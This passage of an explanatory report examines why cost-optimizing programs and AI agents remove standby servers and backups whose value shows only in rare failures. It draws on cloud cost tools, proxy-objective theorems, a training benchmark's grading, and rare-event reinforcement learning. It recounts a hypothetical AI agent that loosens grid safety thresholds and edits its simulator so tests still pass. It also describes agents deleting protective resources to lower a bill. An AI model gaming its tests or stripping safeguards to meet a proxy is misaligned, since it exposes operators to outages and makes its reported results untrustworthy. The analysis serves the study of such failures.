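# Why optimizing agents remove redundancy whose value shows only in rare failures

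## What is protective redundancy, and how does it differ from waste?

Protective redundancy is a duplicate, reserve or backup kept so that a function survives when something else fails. A hospital's diesel generator and the second copy of a bank's database are examples. Both cost money every day but are useful only when the ordinary equipment breaks. The rest of the time they look much like waste, which also costs money but protects nothing. People have long had trouble telling the two apart. In computer systems, software now does part of this sorting. Programs list idle machines, scheduled rules shut them down, and AI agents (language models that take actions through tools) can change or delete the computers a company rents.

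Protective redundancy is redundancy that someone keeps to guard against failure. The general term is broader. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it in its entry *redundancy* (2015) as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". By that definition, a company that pays for two overlapping survey tools also has redundancy. Electropedia adds that the second means can be deliberately different from the first, which lowers the risk of a common-cause failure, where one event disables both.

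### The main forms

Engineers classify redundancy mostly by how much the spare does while everything works. With active redundancy, every unit works all the time, and when one fails the others carry on. NASA's *Active Redundancy* recommends it as a design option when testing and analysis show that a single component is not reliable enough, and illustrates it with an amplifier for space flight. A standby does no ordinary work and takes over when the unit that normally carries the load, called the primary, fails. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* explains that a sensing and switching subsystem has to detect the failure and bring the standby in. In computing, switching to the standby is called failover.

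| Form | While everything works | Everyday example | Computing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active redundancy | Every unit carries some of the load | A car's two headlights | Two web servers that share the visitors |
| Hot standby | Runs in step with the primary but serves nobody | An understudy in costume in the wings | A database copy that receives every change at once |
| Warm standby | Runs at reduced size, or a little behind | An understudy at home who rehearses weekly | A small working copy of a website in another region |
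| Cold standby | Stays off | A spare tire in the trunk | A configured server with the power off |
| Backup | Holds a copy of information | A photocopy of a passport | A nightly copy of a database on separate storage |
| N+1 capacity | One unit more than the N that the load requires | Eleven buses for a timetable that needs ten | Five servers for a load that four can carry |
| Slack | Capacity, stock or time beyond what normal operation needs | An extra hour between two flights | A disk with a third of its space free |

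The labels hot, warm and cold mean slightly different things in different fields. arc42's *Standby/Failover*, a reference page for software architects, defines them by how quickly the spare takes over. A hot spare takes milliseconds, a warm one seconds, and a cold one minutes. ReliaSoft's *Determining the Reliability of a System with Standby Redundancy* defines them by how often the spare fails while idle. By that definition, a hot standby fails as often as it would in use, a warm one fails less often, and a cold one cannot fail until it starts.

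A spare's value cannot be judged by how active it is. In an example from ReliaSoft, a component has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing. Adding an identical spare, with a perfect switch and no repairs, raises that chance to 60% if the spare is a hot standby, 71% if it is warm and 82% if it is cold. The cold spare is the least active but helps most, because in this example it does not wear out while it waits. Real equipment does decay in storage, sometimes with a hidden failure that nobody notices until the equipment is needed, so 82% is an upper limit.

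A colder spare takes longer to bring into service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage, and its *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* ranks the options for a customer worried about losing a whole region of data centers. Restoring from backups is cheapest and takes up to 24 hours. Copying the data continuously, but starting the application servers only in an emergency, cuts that to tens of minutes. A warm standby takes minutes, and running the full workload in several regions at once can reduce the interruption to zero. Cost and complexity rise in the same order, and AWS advises against buying a stricter arrangement than the work requires, so even a standby that offers real protection can be more than a customer needs.

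A standby does not replace a backup. If someone deletes a table by mistake, a hot standby copies the deletion too. AWS therefore tells customers to also keep copies from earlier points in time.

With N+1 capacity, there may be no particular machine that is the spare. Five servers that share a load for four each run at 80%. If one is removed, the remaining four run at 100%, visitors notice nothing, and the monthly bill falls by a fifth. The loss shows only when another server fails, because three servers can't carry the full load.

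### Optimizers, proxy objectives and utilization

An optimizer is any program, model or organization that chooses actions to improve a measured quantity such as cost. Examples include a purchasing department with a savings target and a script that shuts down quiet servers every night. The measured quantity is usually a proxy objective, which stands in for everything the owner cares about. The owner of an online shop wants sales, returning customers and no emergency calls at night, but the program can lower only the monthly bill. The proxy works well as long as lowering the bill also serves the owner's interests, as it does when the program shuts down a server that has no remaining use.

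Utilization, the share of a resource's capacity in use over a period, is a common proxy for whether a machine is worth its cost. A processor that is busy for six minutes in an hour has a utilization of 10%. The figure matters for good reasons. Uptime Institute (2026), which surveys data center operators every year, points out that underused servers burn energy while idle and that fully used ones do more work per kilowatt-hour. It adds that cloud providers have to balance high utilization against availability and responsiveness. The utilization percentage does not measure availability or responsiveness.

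A standby's utilization is close to the worst possible when everything is working normally. AWS sells such a standby for its managed databases. According to AWS's *Multi-AZ DB instance deployments for Amazon RDS*, the service keeps a synchronized copy of the primary database in a separate location, and customers cannot query that copy. The copy exists for failover, so a customer who wants a second database to do useful daily work has to choose another product.

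Operators also tend to hope that AI will improve efficiency. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, the most commonly named benefit of AI in data center operations was higher facility efficiency, chosen by 52% of respondents. Most did not expect the tools to reduce the risk of outages, and Uptime Institute notes that most of the tools are not designed to do so. These answers suggest which quantity buyers will ask an optimizer to improve, though they are opinions about the products and don't prove how the products behave.

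### Two machines with the same readings

Many idle machines are waste. Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, studied activity data from a dozen corporate data centers, collected over six-month periods in 2014 and 2015. They counted a server as comatose if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for six months or more. In companies that had taken no action, about a quarter of the physical servers were comatose, as were about 30% of the virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. At four of the sites, where managers had seen the first year's figures, the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% by the next year.

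The data are more than a decade old, and Koomey and Taylor urge caution about the exact percentages. Still, an optimizer that looks for idle machines in a neglected data center will probably find savings. It will also close some security holes, because forgotten machines seldom get the latest patches.

But a spare that stood ready for those six months and was never needed could meet the same definition. In an earlier paper, Koomey and Taylor (2015) warned that processor and memory readings alone cannot establish that a server is comatose, and told operators to check upstream traffic and user access as well. Those checks help identify a quiet machine that people still use, but they are less helpful for identifying a standby, which has no users until the primary fails.

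Cloud providers' tools identify idle machines from their recent usage. AWS's *Understanding rightsizing recommendations calculations* says the tool recommends terminating a rented virtual machine, and calculates the savings, if the machine's highest processor utilization in the last 14 days was 1% or less. Google Cloud's *Idle VM recommendations overview* describes a test of processor and network use over 1 to 14 days. Google Cloud points owners who "must keep an idle VM running despite its low utilization" to advice on choosing a better size for it, but the calculation doesn't take into account why they must keep it.

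Now picture two virtual machines on one bill. A team set up the first for a trial that ended two years ago. The second holds a copy of a database and would take over if the main one broke. Each peaked at 0.8% processor use over the past two weeks, and each costs $2,000 a month. AWS's rule gives the same advice for both, which is to terminate the machine and save the money. (A busy primary might send its standby enough updates to lift the reading above 1%. A quiet primary would not, and neither would a colder arrangement.)

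The two machines differ in whether any failure would bring them into use. If the main database breaks, traffic moves to the second machine, but no failure would send traffic to the first. A record of past use can't show this difference unless it happens to include a failure, so a longer or more detailed record of normal operation doesn't help. The answer has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a configuration file that names the machine as a replica or from whoever set it up.

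Some of the tools check a database's role as well as its recent use. AWS's *How to optimize Amazon RDS and Amazon Aurora database costs/performance* explains that the company's Compute Optimizer tool labels an ordinary managed database idle only if it has had no connections for a set period (14 days by default, 93 at most) and is not serving as a read replica, a copy that answers queries. For Aurora, another AWS database product, the tool also checks that the database does not belong to the secondary cluster of a global database. The notice asks the owner to check whether the database is needed before stopping or deleting it.

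In February 2026, AWS (2026) refined a similar check for unused NAT gateways, the devices through which machines on a private network reach the internet. The check now covers more metrics over 32 days and also looks at whether the network's route tables refer to the gateway. AWS said it made the change to avoid "flagging critical backup resources". That wording implies that the older check did flag some, though it doesn't show that anybody deleted one. The difference between a backup and waste matters in practice because customers can have recommendations applied without human review. Compute Optimizer's automation feature lets them write rules that apply matching recommendations on a recurring schedule.

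This report covers cases in which an optimizer correctly identifies a resource, correctly observes that it does no ordinary work, and removes it as waste even though it provides protection. It excludes deleting the wrong thing by mistake and deleting capacity that is in use, such as a payroll server that is busy on the last day of the month but was idle during the two weeks of measurement. There is little public evidence that AI agents remove protective redundancy to save money, and accidents of the two excluded kinds are not evidence that they do.

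### What a standby is worth

Suppose a company runs a primary database and a standby that costs $2,000 a month. The primary has a 1% chance of failing in any month, and a failure with no standby costs $500,000. Assume for now that the standby always takes over and that switching to it costs nothing.

| | Probability | Cost with the standby | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month with no failure | 99% | $2,000 | $0 |
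| Month with a failure | 1% | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Average month | | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The $5,000 is the expected loss, 1% of $500,000. Keeping the standby therefore gains the company $3,000 a month on average. The same sum looks less comfortable from the point of view of someone who has to defend the standby at a monthly budget meeting. In 99 months out of 100, on average, it shows a loss of $2,000. In the remaining month it shows a gain of $498,000, the avoided loss minus the fee:

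0.99 × (−$2,000) + 0.01 × $498,000 = $3,000

All of the standby's benefit comes from reducing tail risk, the part of expected loss due to rare, severe outcomes. Without the one bad month, the standby would only add expense.

The half-million is a plausible cost for a bad outage. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 77 operators who had suffered a significant or worse outage in the past three years estimated its cost. Of these, 52% put it between $100,000 and $1 million, and another 19% put it higher. The sample is small and the outages hit data centers rather than single databases, so the figure is realistic but not necessarily typical. The 1% is a convenient number. A hidden failure in the standby, or a common-cause failure that took out both machines, would shrink the gain.

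The standby's $2,000 cost appears on an invoice every month, and a cost tool will label it "savings", but someone has to estimate the $5,000. That means multiplying the probability of a failure, which nobody knows exactly, by a loss that nobody suffers as long as the standby works. A rule that looks only at processor use ignores the $5,000, while an engineer who built the standby after an outage would count it. An AI agent's behavior is harder to predict. It can read the word "standby" in a configuration file and connect it with what engineers have written about standbys, but it may still be working under an instruction to cut the bill.

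## What happens when the objective counts a backup's cost but not its protection?

The monthly bill includes the standby's $2,000 cost but not the $5,000 of expected loss that the standby prevents. An optimizer that minimizes only the bill will therefore remove the standby if it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their proof is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions the conclusion needs.

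### An objective with something missing

The model has a person who cares about L attributes, or features, of the world, and a machine that changes the world on the person's behalf. The machine's objective mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. A state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and a higher number is always better. Four more symbols complete the set-up:

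- U(s) is the person's utility, which rises with every attribute.
- C(s) ≤ 0 is the resource constraint. C also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of a shared resource.
- bᵢ is the lowest value that attribute i can take.
- Ũ is the proxy objective. It depends only on the J mentioned attributes and rises with each of them.

All three functions are continuous. The machine starts from some state and keeps changing it, always within the constraint, until Ũ approaches the highest value it can reach. The model doesn't specify how the machine searches, so the results hold for any method that brings Ũ close to that value.

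Suppose the process settles at some state s*. Then every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum:

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

Suppose the machine has settled at a state where an omitted attribute k is still above its minimum. Lowering k by a small amount ε would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to raise a mentioned attribute j by some amount δ. The proxy does not depend on k and increases with j, so this change would improve the machine's score, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

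This result alone doesn't establish any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be a bad one, since an attribute's minimum can be perfectly acceptable. They prove a separate result about harm. Pick any level of utility u, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimization of the proxy will leave the person at u or worse. This holds for every proxy of this kind if and only if, for every u, the set

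{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any trade between attributes becomes either impossible or undesirable if the machine takes it far enough.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet that condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some positive number. They illustrate this with a video recommendation system whose owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and the community's well-being. When the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, the owner's utility rises at first,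 levels off and then falls. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each eventually left the owner worse off than at the start.

### The standby in the model

Two attributes are enough to describe the standby database. Let s₁ be the money left over at the end of the month and s₂ the money spent on the standby, both in thousands of dollars. The budget is $2,000, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2, and neither can go below zero. To let s₂ vary smoothly, assume that the standby can run for part of the month and covers failures in proportion. (A real one would need time to catch up on missed changes after each restart.) Running it all month costs $2,000 and prevents $5,000 of expected loss, so each dollar prevents $2.50:

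U = s₁ + 2.5 s₂

Ũ = s₁

| Share of the month the standby runs | Money left over (the proxy) | Expected loss prevented | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 90% | $200 | $4,500 | $4,700 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| 0% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

Every cut raises the proxy but leaves the company $1.50 worse off for each dollar saved. The cuts stop when spending on the standby reaches zero. By then the company is $3,000 a month worse off, which is what the standby was worth after its cost.

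The loss stops there because the company can't have less than no standby, so the result about unlimited harm doesn't apply to this example. The example also fails the compactness condition, since a dollar buys the same protection however much the company already has. The maximum loss depends on what the optimizer has access to. For one database it is $3,000 a month, but if the same program can also delete every other copy of the data, the company might not survive.

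An optimizer with the wrong objective can also do well at first. Suppose the company keeps two standbys, each with an independent 1% chance of being broken when needed.

| Standbys | Monthly bill for them | Expected outage loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $0.50 | $4,000.50 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $50 | $2,050 |
| 0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Removing the first of two standbys makes the company about $1,950 a month better off, but removing the second makes it $2,950 a month worse off. The bill falls by $2,000 both times, so a manager who carefully checked the first removal and found it sensible would have no warning about the second.

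### What the proof needs

The proof depends on competition for a shared resource. An agent that minimizes the bill has a reason to delete a standby that costs $2,000 a month, but no reason to delete protection that costs nothing to keep, such as a written recovery plan, because deleting it frees no money.

For the optimizer to remove the backup, the proxy must also not measure protection, even indirectly. If a company charges outage losses to the same account as its servers, the objective includes protection, at least for an optimizer that plans far enough ahead to expect a failure. A tool that compares this month's bill with last month's does not plan that far ahead.

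The theorem also assumes that the machine optimizes completely. It describes the end of the process, and a program that stops after saving 10% may find all of those savings in abandoned test machines. The basic model also assumes that no one intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up better off if someone revises the proxy often enough, or if the machine leaves the omitted attributes alone.

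An AI agent may not fit this model. The proof assumes a machine whose only goal is Ũ, while a language model also has information about what standbys are for. The theorem describes what to expect if the agent optimizes only for cost, and only observation can establish whether it does.

### Why adding "reliability" may not be enough

The natural fix, adding a measure of protection to the objective, can still fail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a hypothetical case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. An electricity company has an AI agent maintain its grid software, and rewards it for a low number of outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most of the outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests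 still pass. Measured reliability improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout goes up.

An objective that penalizes a backup without crediting its protection is worse than one that leaves reliability out, because it counts the protection itself as a fault. A database team could make the same mistake by setting a target for fewer failovers, since the easiest way to reach zero is to switch failover off.

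Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch an objective against any particular failure once someone has identified it. They think the trouble is the number of possible failures, and they express it as a minimum amount of information. Let r* be the designer's true valuation of every possible outcome and r̂ the proxy that the agent maximizes. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is roughly the number of bits about r* that the designer has to convey. For the agent's average result to stay above a safety threshold V†, the bits must satisfy

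I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried, and q is close to the value that results when such an agent expertly pursues an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and grows as q approaches zero.

For illustration, if V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The designer must then convey at least 2,300 bits (a few sentences of text) if p is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach any particular good outcome, so the designer needs to describe a long list of alternatives.

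The size of the bound depends on a strong assumption, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so when the agent learns that one outcome is terrible, it learns nothing about similar ones. Real preferences are related, and anyone who knows that losing the customer database would be bad can guess the same about the payroll database. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but they still assume the groups are independent of one another, and they leave other kinds of generalization to future work. For standbys, the grid example seems to me more persuasive than the bound.

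They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer conveys, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting with no information, provided that the best uninformed strategies aren't all equally good. This fits the two-standby example, where cutting costs modestly helped but cutting them further hurt. The law guarantees only that a suitable degree of optimization exists, so an engineer still has to find it.

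### How cost tools define waste

Most commercial cost tools do much less than the theorem's complete optimizer. They list resources whose usage falls below a threshold over a fixed period, and the standard period in AWS's user guide is still 14 days. In June 2026, AWS extended its idle label to six more kinds of resource and noted that customers can set the period to suit their work (AWS, 2026).

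AWS says it chose 14 days to cover two full weekly business cycles. For WorkSpaces, its rented desktops, the tool waits 63 days, about two monthly billing cycles plus a week, so that it doesn't flag a desktop used only for payroll or month-end accounts. The designers clearly planned for rare use that follows a calendar, but a standby is needed when something fails, which can happen at any time. With a 1% monthly chance of failure, even a 93-day period would include a failure only about 3% of the time.

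The savings figure works much like Ũ = s₁ in the two-attribute model. AWS calculates it as the recurring monthly cost that would disappear. In its example, an idle cluster in DocumentDB, a managed document database, costs $112 a month and shows $112 of savings. A DocumentDB cluster counts as idle after 14 days with no connections. The calculation subtracts nothing for any protection the cluster might provide.

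AWS, however, advises customers to check whether they need the cluster before deleting it. If they don't need it for the moment, AWS recommends stopping it for up to seven days, and if they decide to delete it for good, saving a snapshot first. Whoever checks has to consider the cluster's value as a backup, because the usage figures don't measure it.

AWS has also built some protection for backups into its rules for finding idle resources. When its tool first covered databases, AWS considered both how busy a database was and whether it was a read replica. When AWS (2025) extended the tool to NAT gateways, the devices through which private machines reach the internet, it required 32 days without traffic and a check of whether the gateway appeared in the network's route tables. The stated purpose was to avoid recommending the removal of "critical backup resources". These are the sort of patches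 that Marklund and colleagues have in mind, and each helps with the kind of resource for which somebody foresaw the problem.

Written guidance can blur the difference too, partly because "redundant" can mean either surplus or duplicated for protection. In AWS's *SUS04-BP05 Remove unneeded or redundant data*, it mostly means surplus. The page warns against backing up all data "without considering its criticality" and against storing data redundantly regardless of how durable the storage service already is. It recommends automating the deletion of unneeded data. This is sensible advice, and it often replaces one form of redundancy with another, since it tells customers to rely on the replication built into AWS's storage. But it depends on someone judging how critical the data are, which a usage metric doesn't measure.

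AI agents are also starting to act on such findings, as scheduled rules already do. In 2026 AWS released a public preview of its FinOps Agent, an AI agent for managing cloud spending. It can work on several tasks at once without constant direction, within permissions the customer sets. How such agents learn to judge savings therefore matters more than it did when a person read every list.

### A training task that rewards savings

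*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEV-GYM, a set of 1,170 computer tasks for training AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. One task it describes in detail is a cost review of an invented company's AWS account.

The agent receives an inventory of 430 resources, made up of 220 rented servers, 80 databases and 130 storage buckets. It also gets a price list and a picture of a billing dashboard. The prompt sets these rules:

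| Resource | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Running server | Processor below 20% and memory below 50% | Move down one size |
| Available database | Processor below 25% and fewer than 10 connections | Move down one size |
| Storage bucket | Less than 10% infrequent-access ratio and at least 100 GB | Move to cheaper storage |
| Three items shown only on the dashboard | None | Delete or release |

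The server and database readings are 95th percentiles, meaning that the real figure was at or below them 95% of the time. The other 5% of a 730-hour month is 36.5 hours, so if the reading covers a month, a standby could carry the whole load for a day and still look idle. AWS's rule for terminating a server uses the highest reading, which would reflect that day's load.

The database rule would shrink the standby in the running example, which has 0.8% processor use and no connections. The rule never deletes a database, but a standby one size down may be unable to carry the primary's load after a failover, and nobody would notice until then.

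The correct report contains 148 recommendations: 74 smaller servers, 27 smaller databases, 44 storage moves and the three dashboard items. Together they save $16,395.02 of the $32,629.73 those resources cost each month, or about half. One dashboard item is an idle NAT gateway named "nat-gw-prod-1c". The correct action is to delete it, which saves $32.41 a month.

The "prod" in the gateway's name usually means production, the live system that customers use, and "1c" looks like the label of an availability zone, one of the separate locations within an AWS region. Companies often put a gateway in each zone so that one zone can keep working if another fails, and a gateway in a quiet zone might carry no traffic until then. The gateway could equally be left over from a system that someone moved years ago. The inventory lists names, sizes, states and usage, but it has no column for standby role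 or for how quickly a service must recover. The task also leaves out the route tables, so an agent couldn't apply AWS's own check even if it thought to.

The score has no term for resilience:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Finding the right resources | 30% |
| Choosing the right action for each | 30% |
| Estimating the savings, with full credit within 20% | 25% |
| Completeness of the report | 15% |

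Suppose an agent suspects that the gateway is a backup and leaves it out of its report. With 147 of the 148 resources found, it loses about a tenth of a point out of 100, and its savings estimate is still well within the 20% allowance. The penalty could be much larger in training. Hu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for passing a task and up to 0.25 for progress toward it. If a pass requires a perfect report, leaving out the gateway would reduce the reward from 1.25 to less than 0.25.

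Hu and colleagues generate each task from what they call a latent world, a complete hidden record of the facts from which a program derives the files and the correct answer. This task's world contains usage figures, prices and the three dashboard items. It contains no zone failures, so the gateway protects nothing, and deleting it, as the reference answer does, is the best choice in that world. The researchers took considerable care over the grading, with 14 tests for ways of cheating and two independently written solutions that had to agree. Those checks establish that the score matches the specification, but they can't detect that the specification omits something a real company would care about.

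The task is weak evidence about AI agents. The prompt dictates the rules, so an agent that follows them reveals little about its own judgment. The agent also deletes nothing. It writes a report in a sealed environment with no network, and in a real company someone might read that report before acting on it. The gateway's protective role is a guess based on its name. The task is also only one example from a large and varied set, most of which has nothing to do with cutting costs.

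The skills that the training builds carry over to other work. On five coding and system tasks, including another AWS cost review, Hu and colleagues found that training raised their 27-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.74 to 0.82. On 18 tasks from version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a separate benchmark that the training didn't target, the model's rate of full solutions rose from 4% to 10%. These experiments measured how well the models complete tasks. They didn't test whether the training made the models more likely to remove a standby from a working system under their control.

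## Why does a quiet record make a backup look useless?

Suppose the company in the running example corrects its objective by charging outage losses to the same account as its servers. An optimizer that lowers the total then has good reason to keep the $2,000-a-month standby, but it still has to estimate how often the primary fails. If it works from the company's own records, it will probably find no failures, and the standby will look like a waste of money.

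### How much a quiet period proves

If the primary has a 1% chance of failing each month, its chance of running n months without a failure is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 99.5% for the 14 days that AWS's tools examine by default, 89% for a year and 70% for three years. A failure becomes more likely than not only after five years and nine months. A company can easily go years without an outage even when its standby is worth $3,000 a month more than it costs.

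A clean record is still some evidence that failures are rare. A calculation known as the rule of three shows how much. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in a month, and assume that it stays constant and that the months are independent. The chance of n quiet months in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now rule out every value of p that would have given such a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

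(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The standby pays for itself if p × $500,000 is more than $2,000, which means a failure rate above 0.4% a month. To show from the record alone that the rate is lower, the company needs 3/n = 0.004, or n = 750 quiet months, which is about 62 years. The table uses the exact formula because 3/n is rough for short records.

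| Quiet period | Chance of it if the true rate is 1% a month | Highest monthly rate not ruled out | Expected monthly loss at that rate, with no standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 99.5% | Over 99% | Nearly $500,000 |
| 1 year | 89% | 22% | $110,000 |
| 3 years | 70% | 8% | $40,000 |
| 10 years | 30% | 2.5% | $12,000 |
| 62 years | 0.05% | 0.4% | $2,000 |

Two weeks of silence can't even rule out a database that breaks down nearly every month.

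A manager can reasonably act on less than 95% confidence, so she doesn't have to wait 62 years to decide. Suppose an engineer thinks the monthly failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, which would make the standby worth keeping, or 0.1%, which would not. The average is 0.55%, so she keeps it. One quiet year lowers her confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 47%. After about 77 quiet months, or nearly six and a half years, the average falls below 0.4% and she should drop the standby. That date depends heavily on what she believed before looking at the record.

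The 750 months can also come from many machines. A cloud provider with 1,000 similar databases collects 750 database-months in about three weeks, and can estimate an ordinary hardware failure rate quite well. Pooling works less well for common-cause failures, which hit many machines at once. If all 1,000 databases are in one region, their records cover the same three weeks, and if the region had no power cut in those weeks, the provider has learned very little about how often power cuts happen.

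A working standby also keeps losses out of the accounts. If the primary fails and the standby takes over, that month's outage loss is close to zero, just as in a month when nothing happens. An optimizer that reads only the loss figures will see a quiet record even if the standby has prevented two outages. To learn what the standby is worth, it has to count failovers and estimate what each would have cost without the standby. Otherwise it has to go without a standby until the primary fails, and that first outage costs $500,000.

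### Learning from sampled outcomes

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often estimates an action's value from past rewards, so a record with no failures can mislead it. If the agent learns from a batch of 12 months without a standby, there is an 89% chance that the primary never failed in that batch. Removing the standby then appears to cost nothing, while keeping it costs $2,000 a month. In the other 11% of batches, the primary fails at least once, and removal appears to cost at least $41,667 a month.

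The estimate is correct on average over all possible batches, at $5,000. But an agent that trains on one batch will usually estimate that removing the backup costs nothing. Even with batches of 100 months, 37% contain no failure. Training then rewards the agent for the $2,000 it saves each month, which makes it more likely to remove the backup again.

Somavaji, Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple simulation in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023). Each run has 50 steps, and each step has a small chance of a failure that carries a penalty of 100. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of three failure rates and plotted the total for each run. As failures became rarer, the totals clustered around the most common result, and very few were extreme. The figures below follow from their formula.

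| Failure rate per step | Runs with no failure | Most common total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | −200 | −250 |
| 1% | 61% | 0 | −50 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 0 | −25 |

A typical run gives a fair idea of the average at 5%, but contains no sign of the danger at 1% or below. Somavaji and colleagues therefore fit a separate statistical model to the worst outcomes.

Many learning methods also forget. They keep a running estimate and move it a small fraction of the way toward each new outcome. Suppose that fraction is 5%, and that the agent starts by believing removal costs nothing. One failure raises its estimate to $25,000 a month. Each quiet month then shrinks the estimate by 5%, and after 50 of them it falls below $2,000, so removal looks like a bargain again. (This assumes that the agent keeps learning what removal would have cost, perhaps from a log of failovers. If it learns only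 from its own choices, it may keep the standby after one bad experience and never reconsider.)

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, simulated a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple program built just enough links to connect them all, with no alternative routes, so any broken link cut off part of the network. Each link failed about once in four years and stayed down for about 12 hours. The learner had to estimate the long-run value of operating the network this way. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimate after every step, gave noisy results and converged slowly, even though each training episode covered ten simulated years. In longer runs, it reached the same answer as the method Frank and colleagues proposed.

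Their method, a form of importance sampling, makes failures more common in the simulator and then gives each one less weight. In the network test, it produced a rate at which each link broke about every 54 days. The same method works for the standby. If the simulated primary fails in half of all months, each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and so counts as a $10,000 loss. A quiet month still costs nothing, so the average monthly loss is $5,000, which is correct, and a 12-month batch will almost certainly include a failure.

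However, the weights depend on the true failure rate, which couldn't be learned from the quiet record. Frank and colleagues assume that the rate is known, and expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice. Plain sampling is inefficient, since estimating a 1% monthly rate with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes 9,900 simulated months. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) raise the same problem for safety-critical systems, whose failure rates are usually far lower.

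*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies importance sampling to a decision about backups. Its simulations place small servers near mobile users, such as at cellular base stations. At each step, a learner chose where to run a user's service and where, if anywhere, to store a backup. It received a small penalty for storing a backup and a large one for a failure without a usable backup. The failure rate was 1% per step. Siew and colleagues warn that a learner that encounters failures only at their natural rate "may decide that the storage cost isn't worth having backups".

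With extra simulated failures, the learner came to value backups. In one test with nine possible locations, it valued keeping a backup on a different server at −15, keeping no backup at −75, and keeping the backup on the same server as the service at −81. A backup on the same server is the worst option because the user pays for storage and still loses both copies in a single failure.

When Siew and colleagues then ran the trained programs with failures at the natural rate, their program had a lower overall cost than the ordinary learners, though in the nine-location test its cost was higher in normal periods. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a smaller test with three locations the ordinary learners behaved randomly or nearly so. They had failed to learn the task at all, so their results don't show that they had learned to treat backups as wasteful.

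Some methods handle rare events better than others. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) argues for temporal difference learning, the ordinary technique that struggled in the network test. Because it learns from intermediate steps, it should help most when a failure builds up through stages that are themselves fairly common, such as a disk that logs errors before it fails. It should help less when a failure comes without warning, such as a severed cable.

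### People who learn from experience

People make similar mistakes. Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, where someone reads the possible outcomes and their odds, from decisions from experience, where someone has only past outcomes to go on. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives backing up a hard drive as an example of the second kind, because people typically decide whether to do it without a summary of the odds.

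In one experiment, 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice that counted. One pair offered a certain loss of 3, like the monthly fee for a standby, or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, but only 28% of those who sampled did. The median student drew about 15 samples from the two options together. Someone who draws about half that number, seven, from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

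Barron and Erev had reported a similar pattern in 2003, in experiments where people chose repeatedly and got feedback. Reading the odds first doesn't necessarily prevent it. In one demonstration, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Fox and Hadar proposed in 2006 that it is mostly sampling error: people judge sensibly from samples that contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to the rare events they do see. A longer record or data from other companies would correct a sampling error, but if people also underweight the rare events they see, a manager might remove a standby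 even with an outage on record.

### Language models given the same choices

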